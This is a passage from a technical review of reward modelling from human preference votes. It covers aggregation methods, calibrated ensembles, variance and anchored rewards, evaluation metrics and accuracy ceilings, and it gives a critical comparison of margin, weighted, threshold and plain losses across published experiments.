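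The condition that all pairs are equally common matters in practice because the answers that appear depend on what the language model tends to write. If A–B appears more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A moves into first place without anyone changing their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast number of answers and also changes as developers collect more data.

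The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If two of A's three supporters falsely vote for C over B, B's average falls from 70 to 50 percent and A comes first.

### Several reward models instead of one

Two reward models can represent the five voters exactly if one ranks A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that rank one answer higher then equals the share of voters who prefer it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls this pairwise calibration.

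A set of models can match the votes without corresponding to real groups of people. Suppose voters split 50:50 on every pair of answers A, B and C. Half might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, in which case B is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, in which case A is nobody's favourite. Both cases produce the same pairwise votes, so no method can use those votes to recover the share of people who like each answer best.

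Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If a developer could pick k voters at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error for a pair of answers would be p(1 − p) / k, where p is the share of voters who prefer one of the answers. This is at most 1 / (4k), so twenty-five reward models would be enough for an average squared error of 0.01, however large the population. The paper also proves that removing models with extreme views reduces calibration only slightly. This matters because a method that reproduces every vote will also give some weight to mistaken votes.

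In practice, nobody has access to the voters' complete preferences, so the paper's method trains the models one after another. The first fits the vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining error. The method recalculates all the weights after each addition. The tests used four datasets with several judgments per pair and up to eight models based on Llama 3 8B. Sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six.

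That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the paper treats the single model as predicting 0 or 100 percent for every pair, depending only on which answer scores higher. In the five-voter example, a model limited to those two predictions has an average squared error of at least 0.107. The Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares has an error of 0.031 if we use its actual probabilities. The experiments therefore show that several rankings represent disagreement better than one ranking, but they don't show that several rankings predict votes better than a single model trained on soft labels.

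A small number of annotators also limits how low the measured error can go. With four annotators and a true split of 63:37, even a perfect set of models has an expected squared error of 0.058, because the observed share varies by chance.

The main advantage of separate reward models is that a developer can use each one to train a different language model. The system can then show several answers, let the user choose a model, or pick a model with probability proportional to its weight. This takes more training and storage than a single reward model.

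### A variance for each answer

A cheaper option is one reward model that outputs two numbers per answer, a mean r and a standard deviation s. The standard deviation describes how much people's opinions of the answer vary. If those opinions follow normal distributions, the first answer wins with probability

Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A vote near 50:50 can now mean that both answers are equally good or that opinions about at least one of them differ widely.

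Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They also tried a categorical version, which outputs a probability for each of several possible scores. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, they measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. The cautious versions rank answers by the 1st percentile of their possible scores, which penalizes disagreement:

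| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

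Learning a distribution by itself made the models somewhat worse on these prompts. The improvement came from using the distribution to avoid controversial answers. The mean-and-variance model also showed that the data mixed two criteria. The answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on the combined data.

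Pairwise votes alone can't determine the variances, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor changes no prediction. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the means and standard deviations stayed strongly correlated when the model was trained only on pairs.

Their solution is to ask two yes-or-no questions about individual answers, for example whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These anchors are two fixed thresholds, τ1 and τ2. Let z1 and z2 be the values at which Φ equals the shares of people who place the answer above each threshold. Then

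s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 percent of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 16 percent place it above the upper one, z1 is 1 and z2 is −1, which gives r = 0 and s = 1. If the shares for a second answer are 69 and 31 percent, r is still 0, but s is 2. The two answers would tie in a direct vote, and only the anchors show that people disagree more about the second.

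With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, the results on two datasets were:

| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | With anchors | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
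| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | With anchors | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Adding a variance without anchors makes little difference. Anchors help a lot on RewardBench but much less on PPE-P, where people's preferences determine which answer counts as better. On MultiPref, the model with anchors does slightly worse than one trained on plain vote shares.

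The source of the anchor labels probably explains much of this. In these rows, the labels came from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in other versions they came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro or an existing reward model. No people answered the two questions. The anchors therefore add a strong model's judgment of each answer, which the Bradley-Terry model wasn't given. A fairer test would give both models the same labels. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the variance, and the learned variance may not reflect disagreement among people.

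The anchored models also did better in practice. When Fang and colleagues used them to choose the best of several answers, penalizing a high standard deviation improved the choices. In reinforcement learning, language models trained with anchored rewards kept their quality, while those trained with the unanchored mean-and-variance model soon got worse.

### How much each voter cares

None of these methods can recover how strongly people feel from votes alone. Suppose the five voters could rate each answer from 0 to 10 on a scale that means the same to everyone. Both sets of ratings below produce exactly the votes in the earlier example:

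| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First case: each of the three voters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| First case: each of the two voters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| First case: total | 30 | 7 | 2 |
| Second case: each of the three voters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second case: each of the two voters | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Second case: total | 6 | 23 | 18 |

A has by far the highest total in the first case and the lowest in the second, but the Bradley-Terry model puts B first in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average ratings from comparisons, even with unlimited votes. Their proof that the order can be recovered in some cases assumes that people's ratings vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Random errors of judgment may roughly meet this condition, but it fails when an answer matters a great deal to a few people.

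In one published example, a chatbot advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from low-income families. If 80 percent vote against answers that mention the grant, the reward model learns to score those answers 1.39 lower than answers that leave it out. For the other 20 percent, the information may decide whether they can afford to study. If mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for each wealthy student and 10 points better for each poorer student, it makes the answer 1.2 points better on average.

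Vote shares, and reward models that match them, would show that 20 percent favor the answer, but not how much that group stands to gain from it. A cautious reward that penalizes variance could make matters worse by lowering the answer's score for being controversial, when it is controversial because it is valuable to a minority.

Grades and direct ratings contain some information about how strong a preference is, but people use the scales differently, and anyone who knows that strong opinions count for more has a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

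## Comparing targets on the same data

A developer who can't choose between targets by reasoning alone can train the same network on the same pairs with each target and compare the results. The choice of measure matters almost as much as the choice of target, because some measures depend only on which answer scores higher, while others also depend on the size of the gap. A target can therefore come first on one measure and last on another.

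### Four measures and what they favour

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the winning answer higher. The winner can be one voter's choice or the majority's, and accuracy differs between the two.

Regret is the share of votes that the model gives up by picking the less popular answer. If a share p of people prefers the first answer and p is above one half, picking the second costs 2p − 1. A mistake therefore costs 0.8 on a 90:10 pair and 0.2 on a 60:40 pair. (In reinforcement learning, regret usually means the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour.)

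Cross-entropy is the training loss for soft labels, calculated on test votes. The Brier score again measures the squared error of the predicted probability.

Suppose half of the test pairs have a true split of 90:10 and the other half 60:40, and each pair has one random vote. On average, five imaginary reward models would get these results:

| Reward model | Accuracy on majority's choice | Accuracy on single votes | Regret | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
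| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct gaps | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0.499 | 0.165 |
| Gaps twice too wide | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0.572 | 0.173 |
| Gaps three times too wide | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0.703 | 0.185 |
| Correct gaps, but 60:40 pairs reversed | 50% | 65% | 0.10 | 0.540 | 0.185 |
| Always 50 percent, picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The first three models always pick the more popular answer, so they have the same accuracy and the same regret. Neither measure penalizes the exaggerated gaps that majority labels and margins produce. Accuracy on the majority's choice counts a mistake on a 51:49 pair as heavily as one on a 99:1 pair, which suits unweighted majority labels. Regret suits majority labels with a pair weight of 2p − 1, because the loss then weights each pair as regret does.

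Cross-entropy and the Brier score are lowest when the predicted probability equals the true vote share, so both favour training on vote shares or on one row per vote. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. On cross-entropy, the model with tripled gaps scores worse than random guessing, although it never picks the less popular answer. The model with doubled gaps scores worse than the one that gets every close pair the wrong way round.

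If a model exaggerates all its gaps, a developer can correct this after training by dividing them by a constant. With a constant chosen on separate validation pairs, the second and third models in the table become equivalent to the first. It therefore makes sense to report cross-entropy both before and after rescaling. If a target's results are bad before rescaling and good after, only the scale was wrong. Margin losses need this step for a fair comparison because the margin widens the gaps even when training works as intended.

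### The accuracy ceiling

The model with correct gaps predicts only 75 percent of single votes. It always picks the majority's answer, which gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75,

and no other model can do better without knowing something about the individual voter. In general, the ceiling is the average of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Regret is the distance below this ceiling, which is why the model with 65 percent accuracy has a regret of 0.10.

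The accuracy ceiling depends on how the developer labels the test pairs. If the label is the majority choice of five voters, a model that always picks the truly more popular answer is right on 99 percent of the 90:10 pairs and 68 percent of the 60:40 pairs. This labeling raises the ceiling to 84 percent without any change in the model or in people's opinions.

The average share of annotators who chose the majority option overstates the ceiling for real data, because the majority is only known after counting the votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* lists this share for several datasets, including 63 percent for MultiPref, 74 percent for HelpSteer2 and 84 percent for summaries of Reddit posts. If four annotators voted by tossing coins, the average majority would be 69 percent. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and a lower figure than that, so its figure probably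 includes ties or fractional votes. The summaries have about 7.6 annotators per pair, for which coin tosses would give roughly 65 percent, so most of their 84 percent majority reflects real agreement.

The agreement rate between two random voters gives safer limits. If they agree with probability a, the ceiling lies between

a and ½ + √((a − ½) / 2).

For a given agreement rate, the ceiling on accuracy is lowest when some pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, and highest when every pair has the same split. The agreement rate of 72.6 percent among InstructGPT's labelers implies a ceiling between 73 and 84 percent. A reward model that correctly predicts 72 percent of such votes could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 12 percentage points below the ceiling.

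Benchmarks with a known better answer, such as RewardBench, don't have this limit. A score of 90 percent there and 63 percent on visitors' votes may be equally close to the best possible score on each.

### Setting up a fair test

A single average can hide large differences between models. In the example, two models could both have an accuracy of 70 percent, one with 90 percent on the clear pairs and 50 percent on the close ones, the other with 80 percent and 60 percent. The first has learned every clear preference and guesses on the close pairs. The second gets all the close pairs right but reverses one in eight of the clear ones. Plotting accuracy against the vote gap shows such differences, as Stanford recommends doing with the score ratio for SHP. If the horizontal axis shows the majority's true vote share, the ceiling for single votes is the diagonal.

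A developer can check calibration by grouping the test pairs by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with its average vote share. One vote per pair is enough to detect general overconfidence, because with 1,000 pairs in a group and a true average of 75 percent, the standard error of the average vote share is about 1.4 percentage points. But a model that gave the more popular answer 75 percent in every pair of the example would pass this test without distinguishing a 90:10 pair from a 60:40 one. Detecting that fault requires many votes per pair. For a 60:40 pair, the standard error of the vote share is 22 points with 5 votes and 5 points with 100.

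The squared error between predictions and vote shares also includes chance variation in the votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that this adds a constant on average, the mean of p(1 − p) / n for n voters per pair. The constant is the same for every model on the same test pairs, so it doesn't change their expected ranking. Where a pair has at least two votes and an observed share s, the developer can estimate its part of the constant as

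s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

and subtract it. For a 3:2 vote, this is 0.06.

The training and test sets should have no prompts in common, so SHP keeps all comments on a post in the same part of the data. The four answers in the cheesecake thread, for example, form six pairs. If a developer instead assigns each pair separately, with a 90 percent chance of putting it in the training set, there is a 98 percent chance that both answers in a test pair also appear in training pairs. A network that has memorized that A usually wins can then get A–D right without having learned anything about baking.

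The developer should also test both models on the same pairs, and can then ignore pairs that both get right or both get wrong. If only the first model is right on 80 pairs and only the second is right on 60, the first leads by 20 pairs, with a standard error of about √140 = 11.8. This suggests that the first model is better, but the lead could easily be luck. The test also doesn't show whether the lead would hold in another training run with the same target, so each target needs several runs.

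The last check depends on what the reward model is for. If it will pick the best of several answers, a developer can let it choose among answers from the language model it will be used with and ask people to judge the choices. If it will guide reinforcement learning, the scale of its scores matters as well as their order, so it is fairer to compare the resulting language models when they have drifted equally far from the original than when they were trained with the same penalty on drift.

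### Plain, margin and weighted losses on HelpSteer2

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared three losses on the same graded human preferences. NVIDIA had three to five annotators pick the better answer in each pair from its HelpSteer2 dataset and grade it as slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result to the nearest grade.

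It then removed the 10 percent of pairs with widely spread judgments and the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero. If two annotators found the first answer slightly better and one found the second slightly better, the average was a third of a grade, which rounds to zero, so the pair was removed. Training on vote shares would have kept the pair with a target of 0.67. The remaining 7,118 pairs had much stronger agreement than the raw data, so the experiment tests how to use grades after most of the disagreement is gone.

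All the reward models used Llama 3.1 70B as the base and trained for a single pass, because further passes overfitted. The plain loss ignored the grades. The other two used grades of 1, 2 and 3 as the margin or as the pair weight. In a second version, training started from a reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. The overall scores on RewardBench, in percent, were:

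| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the rating model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Pair weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The rating model alone scored 93.0, so only the weighted loss improved on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that weights use the grades most effectively. Compared with the margin loss, the weighted loss concentrates more of the training on strong preferences that the model gets wrong. When the annotators' grade is 3 but the model puts the loser ahead by 3, the weighted loss pushes the scores with a strength of 2.86 and the margin loss with 1.00. When the model instead has the winner ahead by 1, the two push about equally hard, at 0.81 and 0.88.

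The lead may be partly luck, though. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 93 percent has a standard error of about half a point. The team tried three learning rates per loss, tested up to four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench, and reported the best. Picking the best of up to twelve test results adds more chance to every figure in the table. When training started from the chat model, the weighted loss was 3.2 points ahead of the plain loss on the hardest chat pairs but 1.9 points behind on reasoning.

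The advantage almost disappeared when the team built the same three losses into DPO. The language models trained with the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all slightly below the 55.7 of the model they started from. The weighted version scored highest on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with 8.74 out of 10 against 8.66 and 8.58 for the other two, but the team also used this test to choose checkpoints.

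Wang and colleagues used their best reward model for their main reinforcement learning results, so those results don't show how the three losses would compare in reinforcement learning. Repeating reinforcement learning for every loss would take a lot of compute. Training a Bradley-Terry reward model took 8 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while the two reinforcement learning methods took 50 and 64 hours.

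### Learned thresholds against fixed numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained three small language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, with six losses each. Three losses use numbers that someone sets by hand: margins, pair weights and soft labels. The other three learn thresholds between the grades: the ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, the same with asymmetric thresholds, and the all-threshold loss. The average scores in percent were:

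| Benchmark, data and base model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Symmetric | Asymmetric | All-threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
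| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
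| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |

Afsharrad and colleagues overstate their results when they say their methods consistently match or exceed the others. The symmetric version is best in seven of the twelve rows, but pair weights are best in two, and margins, soft labels and the all-threshold loss are best in one each. Averaged over the rows, the symmetric version leads the best method with fixed numbers by 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. The other two threshold methods do no better on average than margins, and on RM-Bench they do worse.

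Even the symmetric version's lead might not hold if the experiment were repeated, because every result comes from a single training run with the same random seed. The table gives some indication of how much such runs vary. The Mistral and Zephyr models are both chat versions of Mistral 7B, yet on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, soft labels rank last of the six with one and first with the other, a difference of 11 points.

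The symmetric and asymmetric versions should also give similar results. They have the same loss, and if people's grades are symmetric, the asymmetric version can learn symmetric thresholds. It has only three more parameters, in a network with billions. The asymmetric version scored 3 or 4 points lower on average, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as support for the assumption of symmetry, but three extra thresholds can hardly cause that much overfitting. Chance and unstable training seem more likely causes. With a weak penalty, the thresholds barely changed for long periods and then jumped to new values. The team excluded checkpoints from these jumps, which wasn't necessary for the methods with fixed numbers, and adjusted the strength of the penalty for each model and dataset.

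The soft labels in this comparison are probabilities set by hand for each grade, which have little in common with vote shares. Suppose 70 percent of annotators call A slightly better, 30 percent call B slightly better, and "slightly better" means 0.65. The average target is

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.56,

so the model learns a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.85. If all annotators agree that A is slightly better, the vote share is 100 percent but the target is still 0.65. Poor results for these labels are therefore no evidence against soft labels from votes. Afsharrad and colleagues place *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), by Liu, Pan and colleagues, in the same group of methods that turn grades into probabilities. Such a conversion gives the right gaps if the assigned probabilities average out to the true vote share for every kind of pair, and hand-picked values have no particular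 reason to do so.

#### Predicting the grade

A threshold model predicts a grade as well as a winner. On HelpSteer3, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade for about 55 percent of validation pairs and came within one grade for 85 percent. On HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade for 29.7 percent of the 448 test pairs and came within one grade for 72.5 percent, compared with 60.2 and 95.7 percent of the training pairs. The model had evidently memorized many of the training grades.

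A useful baseline for these numbers is to always answer "no difference." In NVIDIA's figures for the same data, 22 percent of pairs have an average grade of zero and another 33 percent are one grade away, so this constant guess would be exactly right about 22 percent of the time and within one grade about 55 percent of the time. The threshold model beats it by 8 and 17 percentage points, respectively, which is a modest improvement.

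Afsharrad and colleagues also trained models with the other losses and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps afterwards. They conclude that thresholds have to be learned together with the rewards, because the best of these models was exactly right on only 16.1 percent of the test pairs. But the constant guess would score higher, and so would thresholds that put every pair in the middle interval. With soft labels, exact accuracy was only 14.7 percent even on the data used to fit the thresholds, so the fitting probably went wrong. A better fit might remove much of the difference in accuracy.

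#### How severe the mistakes are

On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model based on Llama ranked the wrong answer first 433 times, and the symmetric threshold model did so 282 times. When the plain model made a mistake, it scored the wrong answer 3.83 higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the threshold model. Afsharrad and colleagues see this as evidence that the threshold model is much better calibrated.

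The fall in the number of mistakes is meaningful, but the fall in their size mostly isn't, because the two models have different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the threshold model's rewards small, while the plain loss lets the gaps between rewards grow. Dividing the plain model's scores by ten would reduce its average mistake to 0.38 without changing any of its choices. A fair comparison would first rescale each model on validation pairs, or divide the size of its mistakes by its typical gap.

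The count of 282 is also puzzling because it corresponds to 91 percent accuracy on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, while the same method averages 84.3 percent in the main results. That average counts four categories equally, which may explain part of the difference. The main results omit the plain loss, so they don't show whether margins, weights or hand-set soft labels improved on it.

#### Adding noise to the grades

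Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted some of the HelpSteer2 grades before training the symmetric version on Llama. One kind of noise moved a grade up or down by one step at random. The other replaced it with any of the seven grades, each equally likely. The average scores in percent were:

| Corrupted grades | One step, RewardBench | One step, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
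| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Moving every grade by one step did no visible harm. The steps go up and down equally often, so most of the noise averages out. It also never turns a win into a loss, since "slightly better" can become "no difference" or "better", but not "slightly worse". Afsharrad and colleagues instead credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the noise, which they call systematic. Their experiment did not test a systematic error, such as annotators exaggerating every preference by one grade.

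Random grades are more damaging because three of the seven possible grades favor the wrong answer. Replacing half of the grades with random ones reverses about 21 percent of the preferences and lowers RewardBench accuracy by almost 9 points. Replacing all of them leaves the model at about chance accuracy. The experiment includes no other loss, so it doesn't show that thresholds are more robust to noise than a plain loss or a margin.

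The one-step results are perhaps most useful for estimating how much scores vary by chance. If this noise makes little difference, the five runs are nearly repeats, yet their RewardBench scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer would need about five runs per loss for a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error. Many of the differences between methods in the main results are 2 points or less, and each comes from a single run.

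### When the plain loss wins

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, reached the opposite conclusion from the two HelpSteer comparisons. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with eight losses on about 80,000 pairs, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss had the highest average on RewardBench:

| Loss | RewardBench average |
| --- | --- |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 |
| Plain, with all gaps divided by a constant | 93.7 |
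| Focal | 93.6 |
| Focal, with a penalty for near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 |
| Squared error to a fixed gap | 92.3 |
| Separate loss for each answer | 87.6 |

The focal loss reduces the weight of pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap. The tempered logarithm reduces the penalty for very wrong predictions. None of the eight losses uses votes or grades, and the margin in the hinge loss and the squared error is the same for every pair. The experiment therefore tests whether changing the shape of the loss helps by itself, and provides little evidence on whether a developer should use the size of a preference when it is known.

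The top results are also too close to rank. Dividing every gap by a constant only changes the units of the reward, and a network could compensate by making its scores larger. Yet this version lost 1.5 points in the chat category and gained 0.7 in safety, which suggests roughly how much the category scores move for reasons unrelated to the target. The results show that none of the other losses clearly improved on the plain loss, a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' statement that it consistently outperforms them.

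The one loss that clearly failed trains each winner to score above zero and each loser below zero, without comparing them. Its accuracy was 74.9 percent on chat but 94.0 percent on safety, the highest safety accuracy of all eight losses. A harmful answer is bad whatever the alternative, so a fixed zero point makes sense for safety. In ordinary chat, the losing answer to one prompt can be better than the winning answer to another, so a single scale can't put every winner above zero and every loser below it.

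The data also favoured the plain loss, because another reward model had labelled 73 percent of the pairs by scoring five answers and pairing the best with the worst. These labels contain no voter disagreement or accidental clicks and few near-ties, so a hard label loses much less information than it does on a 60:40 vote.

### Why the results conflict

Changes to the data had a larger effect than most changes to the loss. Training the same Gemma model on 700,000 public pairs gave a score of 88.1 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for the 378,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues first assembled and 93.8 percent for the 80,000 they kept. In NVIDIA's experiments, including the 10 percent of pairs with widely spread judgments lowered the best weighted model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered it further to 92.3. Each loss may suit one kind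 of filtering better than another, so results from heavily cleaned pairs may not apply to raw votes.

The amount of training also differed. Wang and colleagues made one pass through the data, Liu and colleagues made two, and Afsharrad and colleagues made eight, then chose a checkpoint from that run. Margins keep pushing the scores of the two answers apart for longer than weights do, so the length of training can affect which does better.

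The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking. On RewardBench, weights beat margins in seven of eight comparisons, counting both versions of NVIDIA's experiment and the six combinations of data and base model in the later one. On RM-Bench, weights won only two of six. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge an answer regardless of its style, and all but two of the 36 models scored below chance (50 percent) on its hardest pairs. Something, probably style, therefore makes the models favor the wrong answer. A loss that changes how strongly they respond to style could then raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on the other.

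Benchmark scores also depend on who labelled the benchmark. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared their best model with the *Skywork-Reward* model on RewardBench's hardest chat pairs. On the subsets with human labels, the two models were within 2.2 points. On those where GPT-4 had chosen the better answer, NVIDIA's model was 11 to 19 points behind. The Skywork training data included pairs labelled by GPT-4, so its model's lead may reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences more than general quality.

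Overlap between training and test prompts could also affect scores, though it seems to have mattered little in these cases. About 5,000 of Skywork's training prompts resembled prompts in RewardBench. Removing them raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas the score should have dropped if the model had benefited from the overlap. NVIDIA's team found 42 similar prompts in its data, and removing them lowered its model's score from 93.7 to 93.3. Both changes are about as large as the differences that supposedly separate the better losses.

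All three comparisons evaluate reward models mainly on whether they pick the right answer. HelpSteer2 has several independent judgments for most pairs, enough to train on the actual vote shares and check the predicted probabilities against held-out votes. None of the three did this, so the experiments by Fang and colleagues remain the more direct evidence on how vote shares compare with majority labels.
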